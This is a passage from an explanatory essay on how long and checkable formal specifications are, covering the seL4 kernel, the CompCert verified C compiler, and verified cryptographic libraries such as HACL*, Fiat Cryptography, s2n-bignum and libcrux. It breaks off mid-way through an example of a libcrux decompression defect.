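Developers can make the kernel faster without lengthening its specification. By 2014 the team had added a shortcut for the most common kind of message, in 287 lines of C. They proved that the kernel still satisfies the same abstract specification. The proof took 5,913 lines, which users don't need to read.

Supporting new processors lengthens the specification. In 2009 it described one ARM processor. By July 2025 it had separate folders for five versions: 32-bit ARM with and without support for virtual machines, 64-bit ARM, RISC-V and Intel's 64-bit processors. About two dozen other files apply to all five. A reader who uses only one version can ignore the other four folders, so the text each reader needs has grown less than the total. But the folders aren't fully independent. In July 2025 a new kind of capability for ARM also required changes to shared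 files and default definitions in the RISC-V and Intel folders.

Greater precision has made the specification longer and less abstract. General Dynamics C4 Systems' *Scheduler* (2014), a version of the scheduler file from before a reorganisation in May 2025, has 207 lines, including comments and blank lines. It still contains the permissive scheduler, described in a comment as "heavily underspecified", but that definition has grown from 5 lines to 17, mainly because it now lets the kernel skip the thread switch when the chosen thread is already running.

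The same file contains the deterministic scheduler that the secrecy proof needs, and its main definition takes about 50 lines. This definition compares priorities, so it answers the question about urgent threads. It also contains a test that a comment attributes to an optimisation in the C code, and a step repeated to help the proof. Neither would interest a reader who only wanted to know which thread runs next.

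The largest addition is support for mixed-criticality systems, in which important and less important programs share a processor. In this version of the kernel, processor time is a resource like memory, and a thread needs a time budget to run. McInerney (2024), in *seL4® verification*, reports that the code grew by about 15%, with new kinds of objects, new system calls and many longer functions. Programs can use the new objects and calls, so the specification has to describe them.

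Some of the new rules follow from how the kernel works. It divides each thread's budget into portions, and the first portion must be at least twice as long as the kernel's slowest operation. If the first portion is too short, the kernel merges it with the following portions until it is long enough. This loop is certain to end only if the whole budget is at least that long, so this minimum budget had to become a rule for the entire system.

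In 2024, McInerney counted 18 verified configurations out of 32. The functional correctness proof for the mixed-criticality version has since been completed on RISC-V, according to seL4's website. The seL4 Foundation's *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation* says this version will become the default once its verification is finished, so its longer specification will then be the standard one. The kernel's interface also continues to change. In *seL4 15.0.0*, Lyons, McLeod and colleagues (March 2026) announced new features and warned that the release is not fully compatible with earlier ones.

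Published totals give little idea of how long the abstract specification is now. The 480,000 lines of Isabelle that the team reported in 2014 include proofs and specifications, and most are surely proof.

People who use only part of the kernel can sometimes read a shorter specification. The *Static Separation Kernel API* is a reduced specification whose only system calls are for notifications, which are simple signals between programs. A proof shows that seL4 is equivalent to this smaller kernel when configured appropriately. Readers then have to check the configuration, but they can ignore the parts of the full specification that describe requests no program in their system can make.

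### Splitting the kernel's transitions

The specification describes each visit to the kernel as a single transition, from when a program calls the kernel until the kernel returns control to a program. This suits proofs about the kernel but is awkward for proofs about programs that run on it, as *Splitting the seL4 Specification* (Sewell, 2025) explains using two threads, X and Y.

Suppose Y calls the kernel to receive a message, and none has arrived. The kernel marks Y as waiting and runs something else. Later X sends a message, and during X's call the kernel copies it into Y's memory and registers and marks Y as ready. Y continues only when the scheduler picks it. For Y, this is one call that returns with a message, but the specification splits it into at least two transitions, and the message is delivered in a transition for X's call. Sewell says that verifying even such a simple exchange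 is difficult, and that he knows of nobody who has done it.

He proposes to split each transition into smaller steps and assign each step to one of the threads. If X is already waiting when Y requests a message, the kernel would check Y's request, take X off the waiting list, fetch the message from X, save it to Y and then clean up. Some calls need more than ten steps. The steps, performed in order, must have the same effect as the original transition so that the existing proof about the C code remains valid. Somebody verifying Y could then use Y's steps and ignore most of the others.

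In September 2025 this work was far from finished. Sewell had proved that the steps add up to the original specification, but the proof had since broken, and he gave no completion date. In a companion talk, Rob Sison described the effort to verify LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4. Its programs make system calls through a small library, which relies on assumptions about how those calls behave. Sison and his colleagues are trying to derive these assumptions from the abstract specification, so that people verifying LionsOS programs don't have to take them on trust.

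## The CompCert C compiler: a one-sentence theorem about two language definitions

seL4's specification describes a single program, whereas a compiler's has to cover every program that anyone might compile. Even so, it is much easier to state. A compiler translates source code into assembly language, a readable form of a processor's instructions, and the result should behave as the source code does.

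CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it translates programs correctly. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues wrote most of it in Rocq so that they could prove theorems about it directly. A tool then turns the Rocq code into an executable program. CompCert's website reports that in March 2026 the compiler passed qualification for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft, in an effort led by the company AbsInt. For the first time, makers of critical avionics software could claim certification credit for their choice of compiler.

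### The theorem

Leroy (2016), in *Formally verifying a compiler*, prints the theorem in Rocq. In more familiar symbols, with S for the C source and A for the assembly program, it is:

```
if    compile(S) = OK(A)   and   A can show behaviour b
then  there is a behaviour b′ such that
      S can show b′   and   b′ ⊑ b
```

The last condition means that b is the same as b′ or improves on it. So if compilation succeeds, every behaviour of the assembly program is a behaviour of the C program or improves on one.

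A behaviour consists of the program's input and output, in order, and whether the program ends normally, ends with a run-time error, or runs forever. Input and output are calls to the operating system and accesses to "volatile" memory, which may be connected to a device. Arithmetic, ordinary memory accesses and running time don't count, so a compiler whose output ran a thousand times too slowly would satisfy the theorem. Leroy pointed out in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009) that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it too, because the theorem applies only if compilation succeeds. He leaves it to testing to show that the compiler accepts the programs people care about.

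The theorem holds in one direction only, because a C program may have behaviours that the assembly program lacks. *CompCert* (Leroy, Blazy and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that computes `f() + g()`, where each function prints its own name. C allows either call to come first. CompCert always calls `g` first, so the assembly program can only print "gf". This is another example of refinement, with the C program as the abstract description.

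"Improvement" has to do with undefined behaviour. The C standard doesn't define what happens when a program divides by zero or writes past the end of an array, and CompCert's definition of C treats these as run-time errors. If b′ is some input and output followed by a run-time error, then b improves on b′ if it begins with the same input and output. After that, b may continue in any way at all. Take this program:

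```
int main(void) {
    int t[2];
    printf("start");
    t[2] = 1;          /* only t[0] and t[1] exist */
    return 0;
}
```

The compiled program must print "start". It may then finish normally, either because the 1 landed in unused space or because the compiler removed a pointless assignment. It may also overwrite the address to which `main` should return and jump somewhere unpredictable. The theorem counts all of these as improvements, even though attackers exploit the last kind of error. (A strict reading of the C standard wouldn't even require "start".) The theorem therefore guarantees little for a program with a buffer overflow, and somebody has to show separately that the source code has no undefined behaviour.

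### What a reader has to check

The theorem is short because "S can show b′" and "A can show b" each depend on the definition of a whole language. Leroy's 2016 slides give the sizes:

| Definition | Lines of Rocq |
|---|---|
| What C programs do | 2,500 |
| What assembly programs do | 400 |
| Memory | 1,500 |
| Machine integers | 1,000 |
| Floating-point numbers | 2,000 |
| Total | 7,400 |

The definitions of behaviour and improvement add to that. Leroy puts the compiler's algorithms at about 10,000 lines, so the specification-to-code ratio is roughly 74%. The 10,000 lines don't include hand-written code for jobs such as printing the assembly program. The specification and the algorithms are both written in Rocq, so this ratio, unlike seL4's 56%, compares texts in the same notation. The proof takes 60,000 lines.

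The ratio probably understates how much the theorem helps. Somebody who read the 10,000 lines of algorithms instead would still have to know what C programs and machine instructions do to tell whether the translation was right, though they might learn it from the C standard and a processor manual instead of from Rocq.

CompCert's (2025) module list for version 3.16 gives no line counts, but it shows how much a reader can skip: the compiler's 20 passes, the eight intermediate languages between C and assembly, the separate program analyses that several passes rely on, and the proofs. Among other things, the passes put small functions directly into the code that calls them, compute constants in advance, and remove useless calculations.

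They can skip the definitions of the intermediate languages because, like seL4's executable specification, these don't appear in the final theorem. A mistake in one of these definitions might make a proof fail, but it can't make that theorem false.

Some of the code that readers can skip isn't verified. One pass decides which values to keep in the processor's few registers, and in the 2009 version it used a fast method that would have been hard to prove correct. Leroy had unverified code choose the registers and a small verified program check the choice. The checker mainly makes sure that two values needed at the same time never share a register. If the check fails, compilation stops, so a bug in the unverified code can't lead to a wrong program.

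Adding an optimisation lengthens the compiler but does not change the theorem. Even so, the definition of C has grown faster than the compiler's algorithms. In 2009 the definition took 1,100 lines and the algorithms about 5,900 (14% of 42,000). By 2016 the definition had more than doubled, while the algorithms had grown by about 70%, if Leroy counted the same way both times.

The reason is that the theorem now covers more of C. In 2009 it started from Clight, a simplified C in which expressions have no side effects, and unverified code translated ordinary C into Clight. Version 1.8 extended the verified part to side effects in 2010, and version 3.10 extended it in 2021 to bit fields, which pack several small numbers into one machine word. Each change removed some unverified code that users had to trust but added definitions for readers to check. seL4's developers made the same tradeoff when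 they included the format of requests in its specification.

The assembly definition is short because it covers only the instructions that CompCert generates, a fraction of those a processor supports. Each step executes one instruction and updates the registers and memory, much as a processor manual describes. CompCert now supports five processor architectures, each with its own definition, but users need to read only the one for their processor.

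### One rule from the definition of C

CompCert's *Module Csem* defines C by listing the steps that a running program can take. It has 38 rules for statements and function calls and 24 for expressions. This one describes an `if` statement after the program has worked out the condition (with longer variable names and added comments):

```
| step_ifthenelse_2: forall func value type yes no rest vars memory b,
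    bool_val value type memory = Some b ->      (* if the value counts as b, true or false, *)
    sstep (ExprState func (Eval value type)     (* a program that has just computed it *)
             (Kifthenelse yes no rest) vars memory)   (* as the condition of an "if" *)
       E0                                       (* can, without any input or output, *)
       (State func (if b then yes else no) rest vars memory)   (* go on to yes or no *)
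```

Here `yes` and `no` are the two branches of the `if` statement, `func` is the current function, `rest` is the work that remains afterwards, and `vars` records where the local variables are. The step changes neither the variables nor the memory. The rule depends on `bool_val`, defined elsewhere, which decides whether a value counts as true. Loops need more rules, five for `while` and seven for `for`, because a loop can end in several ways. The rule for operators such as "+" is short only because another module defines what they do.

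If the program never set the variable it is testing, `bool_val` returns no truth value and the rule doesn't apply. No other rule applies either, so the program is stuck, which CompCert treats as a run-time error. Much of C's undefined behaviour appears in the definition only as cases that no rule covers.

This makes omissions dangerous. If CompCert's developers had left a rule out of the C definition, every C program that needed it would count as having undefined behaviour. The theorem would guarantee almost nothing about those programs, and the proof would have been easier. In the assembly language definition, the dangerous mistake is to leave out something the processor really does, because the proof then doesn't have to cover it.

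The definition has to account for the compiler's freedom to choose the order in which it evaluates the parts of an expression. If x is 0, `(x = 1) + (10 / x)` works from left to right but divides by zero from right to left, so the definition has to treat it as an error. Checking only whether the program gets stuck would miss some errors. In `f() + (10 / x)`, where `f` never finishes and x is still 0, the program can always take another step inside `f`, so it never gets stuck, but the compiler might do the division first. The definition therefore requires that at every moment no part of the expression that the compiler could choose next is stuck. A comment in the module explains this, and many readers would need it.

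### How people check the definitions

In his slides, Leroy compares CompCert's theorem with Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement of Fermat's theorem fits on one slide, even with addition and multiplication defined, however hard the proof is. Leroy remarks of his own theorem, "Not obvious that we proved the right thing!" He had already written in 2009 that perhaps the most delicate issue was whether the formal definition agreed with the C standard and common practice. He thought the definitions were small enough, relative to the compiler, for experts to review and test. Those experts would need to read Rocq and know the C standard well, including its many subtle points.

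People who don't know Rocq can still test the definition of C. Since 2011 CompCert has included a reference interpreter, which runs a C program by following the definition's rules and reports undefined behaviour when no rule applies. Its developers proved that the interpreter follows the definition. A C programmer can therefore write a small program, decide from the standard what it should do, and compare that with the interpreter's result. Leroy also suggests using executable definitions in discussions with standards committees.

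Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, describe a mistake in CompCert's definition that the interpreter exposes. A program that writes to a bit field in an uninitialised word and then reads the bit field back should get the value it wrote. CompCert's definition made the result undefined, because it computed the new word from the old, undefined one. The interpreter stops with an error on such a program. An optimisation that replaced the undefined value with an arbitrary one could have passed the proof and broken a valid program, although Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no optimisation that did so.

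Using the definitions in other proofs also tests them, in a way. If somebody can't prove that a correct C program works, a missing rule may be the reason. *Formal Verification of the Safegcd Implementation* (2025), which relies on CompCert's definition of C to verify cryptographic code, calls the definition mostly reliable but mentions small past errors. For example, C lets a program form a pointer to just past the end of an array, and CompCert didn't define such pointers properly until 2013.

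### Mistakes that the proof could not catch

Monniaux and Boulmé looked for everything that could make CompCert produce wrong code. They found no problems in the verified parts. They considered it unlikely that a bug in the proof checker or in the translation from Rocq would do harm by accident. The actual errors were mistakes in definitions and in unverified code.

The most instructive mistakes in the definitions concern pseudo-instructions, which are single instructions in CompCert's assembly language that stand for several real ones. Copying a block of memory is one example. The real instructions may overwrite a register to hold intermediate results, so the definition must list every register that a pseudo-instruction may change. For some pseudo-instructions on 32-bit ARM, 64-bit ARM and RISC-V, the list was incomplete.

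As far as Monniaux and Boulmé could tell, no program came out wrong, because CompCert didn't keep lasting values in those registers. But the following could have happened:

1. A processor keeps the address to which the current function should return in a particular register. Some pseudo-instructions used this register for intermediate results, and the definition left it out of the list.
2. Many compilers save time in functions that call no other functions by leaving the return address in its register instead of also storing it in memory.
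3. A developer adds this optimisation to CompCert for 64-bit ARM or RISC-V. According to the definition, nothing in such a function changes the register, so the proof succeeds.
4. The compiled function uses one of these pseudo-instructions, loses its return address and jumps to the wrong place.

CompCert used a limited form of this optimisation, but only on PowerPC. Comparing the list with the code that expands the pseudo-instructions could have prevented the mistake. Reading the definition alone would hardly have revealed it, because nothing in an incomplete list of registers shows that any are missing.

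A version of CompCert for Kalray's KVX processor had a subtler mistake in its definition of a special load instruction, which returns 0 for an invalid address instead of stopping the program. The developers copied this rule from the manual, but their definition treated any address that C doesn't allow the program to read as invalid. The processor checks only whether the address is on a valid page of memory. An address just past the end of a variable may well be on a valid page, and then the instruction returns whatever is stored there. The developers corrected the definition to make the result of such a load undefined.

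CompCert also assumes that a program's request for more memory always succeeds. In theory, an optimisation could use this assumption to remove the program's check for failure, and the proof would allow it. Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no optimisation that did this.

Most of the bugs were in the compiler's unverified final stage, which expands pseudo-instructions and prints the assembly program as text. Some rarely used multiply-and-add instructions had their arguments in the wrong order. The KVX version printed "and" instead of its negation, "nand". On four architectures, the code for copying memory could be wrong when two of its registers were the same, and CompCert gave no warning. These are ordinary programming errors, and Monniaux and Boulmé recommend testing every case systematically. AbsInt also sells a tool, Valex, that compares the finished executable with the assembly program inside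 the compiler.

Developers can also move such code into the verified part. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes doing this for memory copies in a version of CompCert for nuclear power plant control systems. A verified pass now breaks each copy into pieces that the processor can move one at a time, and the unverified code only has to translate each piece. The change also made the functions that copy input signals 1.64 times as fast on average. But it required changes to CompCert's memory model, which is one of the definitions readers have to check.

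The best-known evidence that CompCert's proof works in practice comes from Csmith, a program that generates random C programs to test compilers. Leroy quotes its developers, who in 2011 reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in the compilers they tested. They used about six years of processor time to test CompCert. By early 2011, its development version was the only compiler they tested that they could not get to generate wrong code. Earlier versions had bugs, but these were in the unverified parts.

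This is strong evidence about the verified passes, but weaker evidence about the definitions. Csmith exposes a mistake only if a compiled program goes wrong. The incomplete lists of registers didn't cause any wrong code at the time, so no amount of random testing would have revealed them.

A definition can easily miss something outside the processor, as a more recent compiler shows. In *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean*, Rinard (2026) describes supervising the AI coding agent Claude Code while it wrote a compiler, the definitions of both languages and all the proofs in 34 days. The compiler stored values in register x18, which macOS reserves for its own use on ARM processors. The ARM definition describes the hardware, where x18 is a register like any other, so a correct proof could easily have missed the problem. A test exposed it. Rinard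 didn't read any of the verified code, but he says audits can be essential for specifications.

### One definition for many programs

The 7,400 lines of definitions would be a lot to read for a single program, but they apply to every program that CompCert compiles, so one careful review benefits all of its users. seL4's specification, by contrast, is useful only to people who use seL4.

Other tools also build on CompCert's definitions. Verifiable C, a system for proving C programs correct, uses CompCert's definition of Clight, and the safegcd proof uses Verifiable C. Verasco, a verified program that checks C code for possible run-time errors, uses one of CompCert's intermediate languages. Several other projects use the same definition of floating-point numbers as CompCert.

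If the proof about a program and the proof about the compiler use the same definition of C, readers no longer have to check that definition. Leroy showed in 2009 that the compiled program satisfies any specification of observable behaviour that the source program satisfies. Combining the two proofs makes C just another intermediate language. By the 2016 figures, readers would then have 4,900 lines of definitions to check, plus the program's own specification.

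This works only if the definitions are the same, which is why seL4 can't simply use CompCert to complete its proof. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, who says that CompCert uses a different logic from seL4's Isabelle proofs and that "we cannot be certain that its assumptions on C semantics are the same". The two projects have good reasons to define C differently. CompCert has to compile other people's programs, so it stays close to the standard. A kernel manages memory itself, so seL4's definition has to allow some things that the standard doesn't define. If CompCert's definition counted one of these as a run-time error, its theorem would guarantee nothing about the kernel from that point on. seL4's developers avoid the problem by checking the machine code that an ordinary compiler produces.

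Other projects take their definition of C from a compiler. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether generated C code matches the higher-level program it came from. Clang, an unverified compiler, first translates the C into a simpler language, and the tool then analyzes the result. A different compiler, another version of Clang or even different settings could in principle give the same C code another meaning, and the developers leave it to users to make sure this doesn't happen. They plan to reconsider CompCert, which didn't support many of their users' processors when they first tried it.

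## Verified cryptography: short formulas and long optimised code

Most cryptographic functions are far simpler than C, which is hard to specify because it has so many features and special cases. Two programs can read each other's encrypted messages only if both compute exactly the same function, so standards bodies publish each function in full, as formulas or pseudocode. A formal specification can follow the standard almost line by line. Fast implementations look quite different because programmers rewrite them for each kind of processor.

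X25519, which browsers and servers use to agree on a secret key when they connect, is an example. In *Efficient Verification of Optimized Code*, Schoolderman, Moerman and colleagues (2020) verified an implementation for 8-bit microcontrollers that has more than 3,000 lines of assembly. A mistake in such code may affect only a tiny fraction of inputs, so tests rarely find it. Slides from AWS (2024), Amazon's cloud computing business, describe a bug in a rarely used path of an X25519 implementation. The error rate was very low, but customers noticed because AWS was handling 50 million requests a second.

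### Multiplication modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19

X25519 calculates with whole numbers modulo the prime p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19, which means that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by p. In s2n-bignum, AWS's library of verified assembly code, one formula specifies the result of a multiplication:

```
(m * n) MOD p_25519
```

Processors can't multiply 255-bit numbers directly, so programmers split each number into smaller pieces called limbs. Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2020), in *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*, give a common layout for 64-bit processors, with five limbs of 51 bits:

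```
x = x0 + 2⁵¹·x1 + 2¹⁰²·x2 + 2¹⁵³·x3 + 2²⁰⁴·x4
```

The code uses only 51 bits of each 64-bit limb, although four full limbs could hold the number. The spare bits let the code add numbers limb by limb and carry later. A number can double 13 times before any limb can overflow.

A smaller example shows how multiplication works. Take 997, which is 1000 − 3, as the modulus, and use decimal digits as limbs. To multiply 123 by 456, multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other and add up the products in each column:

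```
ones             3×6              = 18
tens             3×5 + 2×6        = 27
hundreds         3×4 + 2×5 + 1×6  = 28
thousands        2×4 + 1×5        = 13
ten thousands    1×4              =  4
```

Dividing 1000 by 997 leaves 3, so every thousand can become 3 ones and every ten thousand can become 3 tens. That adds 39 ones and 12 tens, which makes 57 ones, 39 tens and 28 hundreds. The code carries only after this step. The 57 ones become 7 ones and 5 tens, the 44 tens become 4 tens and 4 hundreds, and the 32 hundreds become 2 hundreds and 3 thousands. Those 3 thousands become 9 more ones. The result is 16 ones, 4 tens and 2 hundreds, or 256, which is the remainder when 123 × 456 = 56,088 is divided by 997.

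The same trick works for 2²⁵⁵ − 19, because dividing 2²⁵⁵ by it leaves 19. If s and t are the numbers to multiply, the five columns are:

```
r0 = s0·t0                                 + 19·(s1·t4 + s2·t3 + s3·t2 + s4·t1)
r1 = s0·t1 + s1·t0                         + 19·(s2·t4 + s3·t3 + s4·t2)
r2 = s0·t2 + s1·t1 + s2·t0                 + 19·(s3·t4 + s4·t3)
r3 = s0·t3 + s1·t2 + s2·t1 + s3·t0         + 19·s4·t4
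r4 = s0·t4 + s1·t3 + s2·t2 + s3·t1 + s4·t0
```

The code then carries from each column into the next. It multiplies the overflow from the last column by 19 and adds the product to the first.

Fast implementations save time by leaving out carries that the programmer believes unnecessary. They can't decide at run time whether to carry, because the time taken might then reveal something about the secret key. *HACL* (Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) reports that carry mistakes were the leading cause of wrong results in the cryptographic code of OpenSSL, a widely used library.

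The result may also be p or larger, just as 998 can stand for 1 in the small example. The code has to remove the excess before sending the number to another program. A popular C implementation of X25519 once left out a necessary step of this kind. Zinzindohoué and colleagues based the X25519 code in their verified library, HACL*, on that implementation. Their specification rules out the mistake, because it defines the bytes to send as the encoding of a number below p. The proof also showed that every multiplication did one carry too many. Without those carries, the code ran about 2% faster than the original, and the specification stayed the same.

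### Generating the code with a proof

Erbsen and colleagues developed Fiat Cryptography, which generates this kind of arithmetic code together with a proof. It starts from templates in Rocq that describe methods like the one above but leave open the prime, the number of limbs and the order of the carries. The researchers proved the templates correct for every choice of these parameters. Once a user has chosen them, a verified compiler takes two steps:

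1. It replaces loops and lists with a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications, since it now knows the number of limbs.
2. It works out how large each intermediate result can be and chooses a variable of the right size. If two numbers are each at most 2³¹, their sum can be 2³². That is just too large for 32 bits, so the compiler uses 64.

A small unverified program then prints the result as C. Users have to trust this program, Rocq's proof checker and the C compiler. When the researchers first ran their code for P-256, another common curve, a bug in the compiler GCC caused wrong results.

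Google's BoringSSL library adopted the generated code, and Erbsen and colleagues estimated in 2020 that about half of all secure connections from web browsers used it. BoringSSL's developers later generated a new version of the X25519 arithmetic without consulting Erbsen's team. The new version needed no further proof because the templates were already correct for any parameters.

People who use these functions directly have to check one more definition, which gives the number that a list of limbs represents. If that definition gave 0 for every list, a function that did nothing would satisfy the formula for multiplication. HACL*'s theorem about X25519 relates input bytes to output bytes, so its readers can ignore limbs, just as readers of CompCert's theorem can ignore the intermediate languages.

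### Line counts for HACL*

HACL*'s developers wrote its specifications and implementations in F*, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and a tool translated the implementations into C. These are their line counts from 2017:

| Algorithm | Purpose | Specification | Code and proof | Generated C | Specification ÷ C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | Signatures | 148 | 7,219 | 2,479 | 6% |
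| X25519 | Key agreement | 73 | 1,901 | 798 | 9% |
| Poly1305 | Detecting altered messages | 45 | 3,208 | 451 | 10% |
| Salsa20 | Encryption | 70 | 651 | 372 | 19% |
| ChaCha20 | Encryption | 70 | 691 | 243 | 29% |
| SHA-256 | Hashing | 96 | 622 | 313 | 31% |
| SHA-512 | Hashing | 120 | 737 | 357 | 34% |
| HMAC | Detecting altered messages | 38 | 215 | 28 | 136% |

The whole library has 801 lines of specification. The paper gives a total of 7,225 lines of C, but the rows of its table add up to 5,898, so the specification is either 11% or 14% as long as the code. The 801 lines include a second description of ChaCha20, 100 lines long, for processors that can work on four numbers at once. Readers can skip it, because the developers proved it equivalent to the first.

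The specifications of the first three algorithms in the table save the most reading because those algorithms do arithmetic with large numbers. The C code for SHA-256, however, performs much the same operations as its specification, in much the same order. The main difference is that the C code computes a table of 64 values in advance, while the specification works out each value when it is needed. Someone who knows C could check either. HMAC mostly consists of two calls to a hash function, so there is almost nothing to optimise.

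The saving also depends on how fast the code has to be. TweetNaCl, a deliberately compact library, implements Salsa20, SHA-512, Poly1305, X25519 and Ed25519 in 700 lines of C, including functions that combine them. HACL*'s specifications of those five algorithms take 456 lines, or 65% as many. TweetNaCl takes nearly 14 times as long as HACL* to do an X25519 calculation, so most of the extra length of HACL*'s C code is there to make it faster. Despite its short length, TweetNaCl also turned out to contain a carrying bug.

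### Specifications that cryptographers can read

Cryptographers are well placed to notice mistakes in these specifications, but few of them know F*. Cryptol and hacspec are languages for specifications that they can compare with the published standard. Cryptol, developed by the company Galois, has built-in notation for words of a fixed size and for common operations on bits. This is the basic step of ChaCha20 in Cryptol:

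```
quarterRound : [4][32] -> [4][32]
quarterRound [a, b, c, d] = [a2, b2, c2, d2]
  where
    a1 = a + b
    d1 = (d ^ a1) <<< 16
    c1 = c + d1
    b1 = (b ^ c1) <<< 12
    a2 = a1 + b1
    d2 = (d1 ^ a2) <<< 8
    c2 = c1 + d2
    b2 = (b1 ^ c2) <<< 7
```

Here `[4][32]` means four words of 32 bits, `+` wraps around, `^` is exclusive or, and `<<<` rotates the bits of a word. The standard writes the first two steps as `a += b; d ^= a; d <<<= 16;`. Cryptol needs extra names such as `a1` because its variables can't change.

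Hacspec is a subset of Rust, so Rust programmers can read it without learning a new language. The company Cryspen describes it as the common specification language of libcrux, a library that combines verified code from several sources. Firefox, OpenSSH and Signal use libcrux's post-quantum code, according to the OpenSSL Conference's *High-Assurance Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2025). A libcrux document on Rust Digger describes a proof that hacspec's specification of Poly1305 is equivalent to HACL*'s. The proof is a useful check on both specifications.

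A specification can be easy to read even when the proof covers only some inputs. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* uses an automatic tool to prove that optimised encryption and hashing code from AWS matches its specifications, but only for certain input lengths. The developers chose lengths that exercise every branch of the code, and a reader would need to check that choice as well as the specification. For key agreement on the curve P-384, AWS automatically translates a Cryptol specification into Rocq, which is better suited to general mathematical arguments.

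Specifications in F*, Cryptol and hacspec can also run, so people can test them on the examples that accompany a standard. Zinzindohoué and colleagues did this, but noticed that the usual examples for SHA-256 omit important lengths such as 55 bytes. SHA-256 processes 64-byte blocks and adds at least 9 bytes to every message, so a 55-byte message is the longest that fits into one block. Some padding mistakes may show up only at that length.

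### Post-quantum schemes

ML-KEM does the same job as X25519 but is meant to resist quantum computers. It calculates with lists of 256 numbers modulo 3,329, and much of its standard, FIPS 203, describes how to sample, compress and encode them. For example, both computers have to derive the same lists from the same stream of random-looking bytes. In Python, the rule is:

```
def sample(stream):
    result = []
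    while len(result) < 256:
        b0, b1, b2 = next(stream), next(stream), next(stream)
        for v in (b0 + 256 * (b1 % 16), b1 // 16 + 16 * b2):
            if v < 3329 and len(result) < 256:
                result.append(v)
    return result
```

The function turns three bytes into two numbers from 0 to 4,095 and rejects those that are too large. Both computers must read the bytes in the same order and reject the same numbers, so no simple formula can replace the loop, and the specification is itself a small program.

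*Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* (Kostic and Chapman, 2026) gives line counts for proofs about ML-KEM code that AWS uses. The number theoretic transform (NTT), which speeds up the multiplication of polynomials, takes 500 lines of ARM assembly and 300 to 400 lines of proof. Sampling takes 150 lines of assembly and 2,800 lines of proof, or about 19 lines of proof for each line of code. These counts don't include specifications, but they show that the short sampling loop was much harder to verify than the NTT.

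Proofs like these are getting easier to produce. Kostic gave the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 the code and proof for ML-KEM's transform, and the code for the related signature scheme ML-DSA. Claude drafted a corresponding proof for ML-DSA, and Kostic corrected it with Claude's help. This work, including the inverse transform, took two weeks, and the proof for ML-DSA's sampling took another week.

The reader still can't rely on a specification of ML-KEM as a whole. The C code around the assembly has proofs of memory safety and type safety, but not of functional correctness. s2n-bignum's documentation says that no machine-checked proof connects the C interface through the assembly to the cryptographic specification. It also says that the case for simple specifications is weaker for the hash function SHA-3, whose specification resembles a program.

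### Timing, interfaces and protocols

The formula for multiplication doesn't restrict running time, so code can satisfy it and still take longer for some keys than for others, a difference attackers can exploit. In a bug called KyberSlash, several implementations of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, gave correct results but divided secret numbers with an instruction whose running time depended on those numbers. According to slides from the OpenSSL Conference, the libcrux team found the bug while verifying its own code.

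A second requirement can prevent many such leaks. Secrets must not affect which instructions run, which memory addresses they use, or the operands of variable-time instructions. This requirement is the same for every function, so readers need to check its definition only once. Since late 2025, s2n-bignum has included proofs of this property. They cover the finished machine code but assume that the processor runs the remaining instructions in constant time. HACL* uses a simpler method, in which programmers store secrets in a special type that they can't compare, divide or use as an array index. This restricts the source code, but a compiler may turn harmless code into a branch that depends on a secret.

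Interfaces add requirements that cryptographic standards leave out. The SHA-256 standard defines the hash of a complete message, but many programs supply a message in pieces, so HACL*'s specification has to keep track of everything the program has hashed so far. Some s2n-bignum functions require inputs below the modulus, or input and output buffers that don't overlap. The library's documentation warns that callers may not see these conditions in the C header file.

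Protocols lengthen specifications much more. The SHA-2 standard is 25 pages long, while the standard for TLS 1.3, which protects most web traffic, is 160. The TLS standard defines the format of every message, the allowed orders of messages, when keys change, and the response to each kind of error. Each side has to keep track of the exchange, so a specification needs a list of states and rules for moving between them. The mistake in Philipp's SSH implementation, where an AI agent swapped two fields, was a protocol error, and verified ciphers would not have prevented it. To show that a protocol is secure, people also have to define what an attacker can do and what must remain secret.

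### Defects in libcrux

In February 2026, Nadim Kobeissi began publishing defects in Cryspen's libraries. *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), from his company Symbolic Software, objects that Cryspen advertised libcrux as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance". *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, a Cryspen library for encrypting messages to a public key. It places nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. The table sorts the main ones slightly differently because two of the nine are misuse, in which unverified code calls a correct function in an unsafe way.

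| Defect | Kind |
|---|---|
| Replacement for a processor instruction gives wrong results on some machines | Unverified code |
| Wrapper around HACL*'s Ed25519 code adjusts a key twice | Unverified code |
| Malformed message crashes the program | Unverified code |
| Signature checker for ML-DSA breaks two rules of its standard | Unverified code |
| Message counter returns to 0, so the cipher receives a number that must never repeat | Misuse |
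| Caller doesn't reject an X25519 result of 0, which an attacker can force | Misuse |
| ML-KEM decompression rounds wrongly | Wrong specification |
| ML-KEM encryption omits an inverse transform | Wrong specification |
| Multiplication in ML-DSA has the wrong definition | Wrong specification |
| Statement in a proof claims that 12-bit numbers fit into one bit | False proof step |

The first defect caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Symbolic Software also complained that libcrux's ECDSA code lets people turn a valid signature into a second valid one. The ECDSA standard allows this, so it is a defect only for programs that need signatures to be unique.

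Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) explains the decompression mistake. ML-KEM compresses numbers to d bits and later expands a compressed value y to y × 3329 / 2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number. Integer division rounds down, so the specification has to add half the divisor first:

```
correct:    (y × 3329 + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d
libcrux:    (y × 3329 + 1664)    / 2^d
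```

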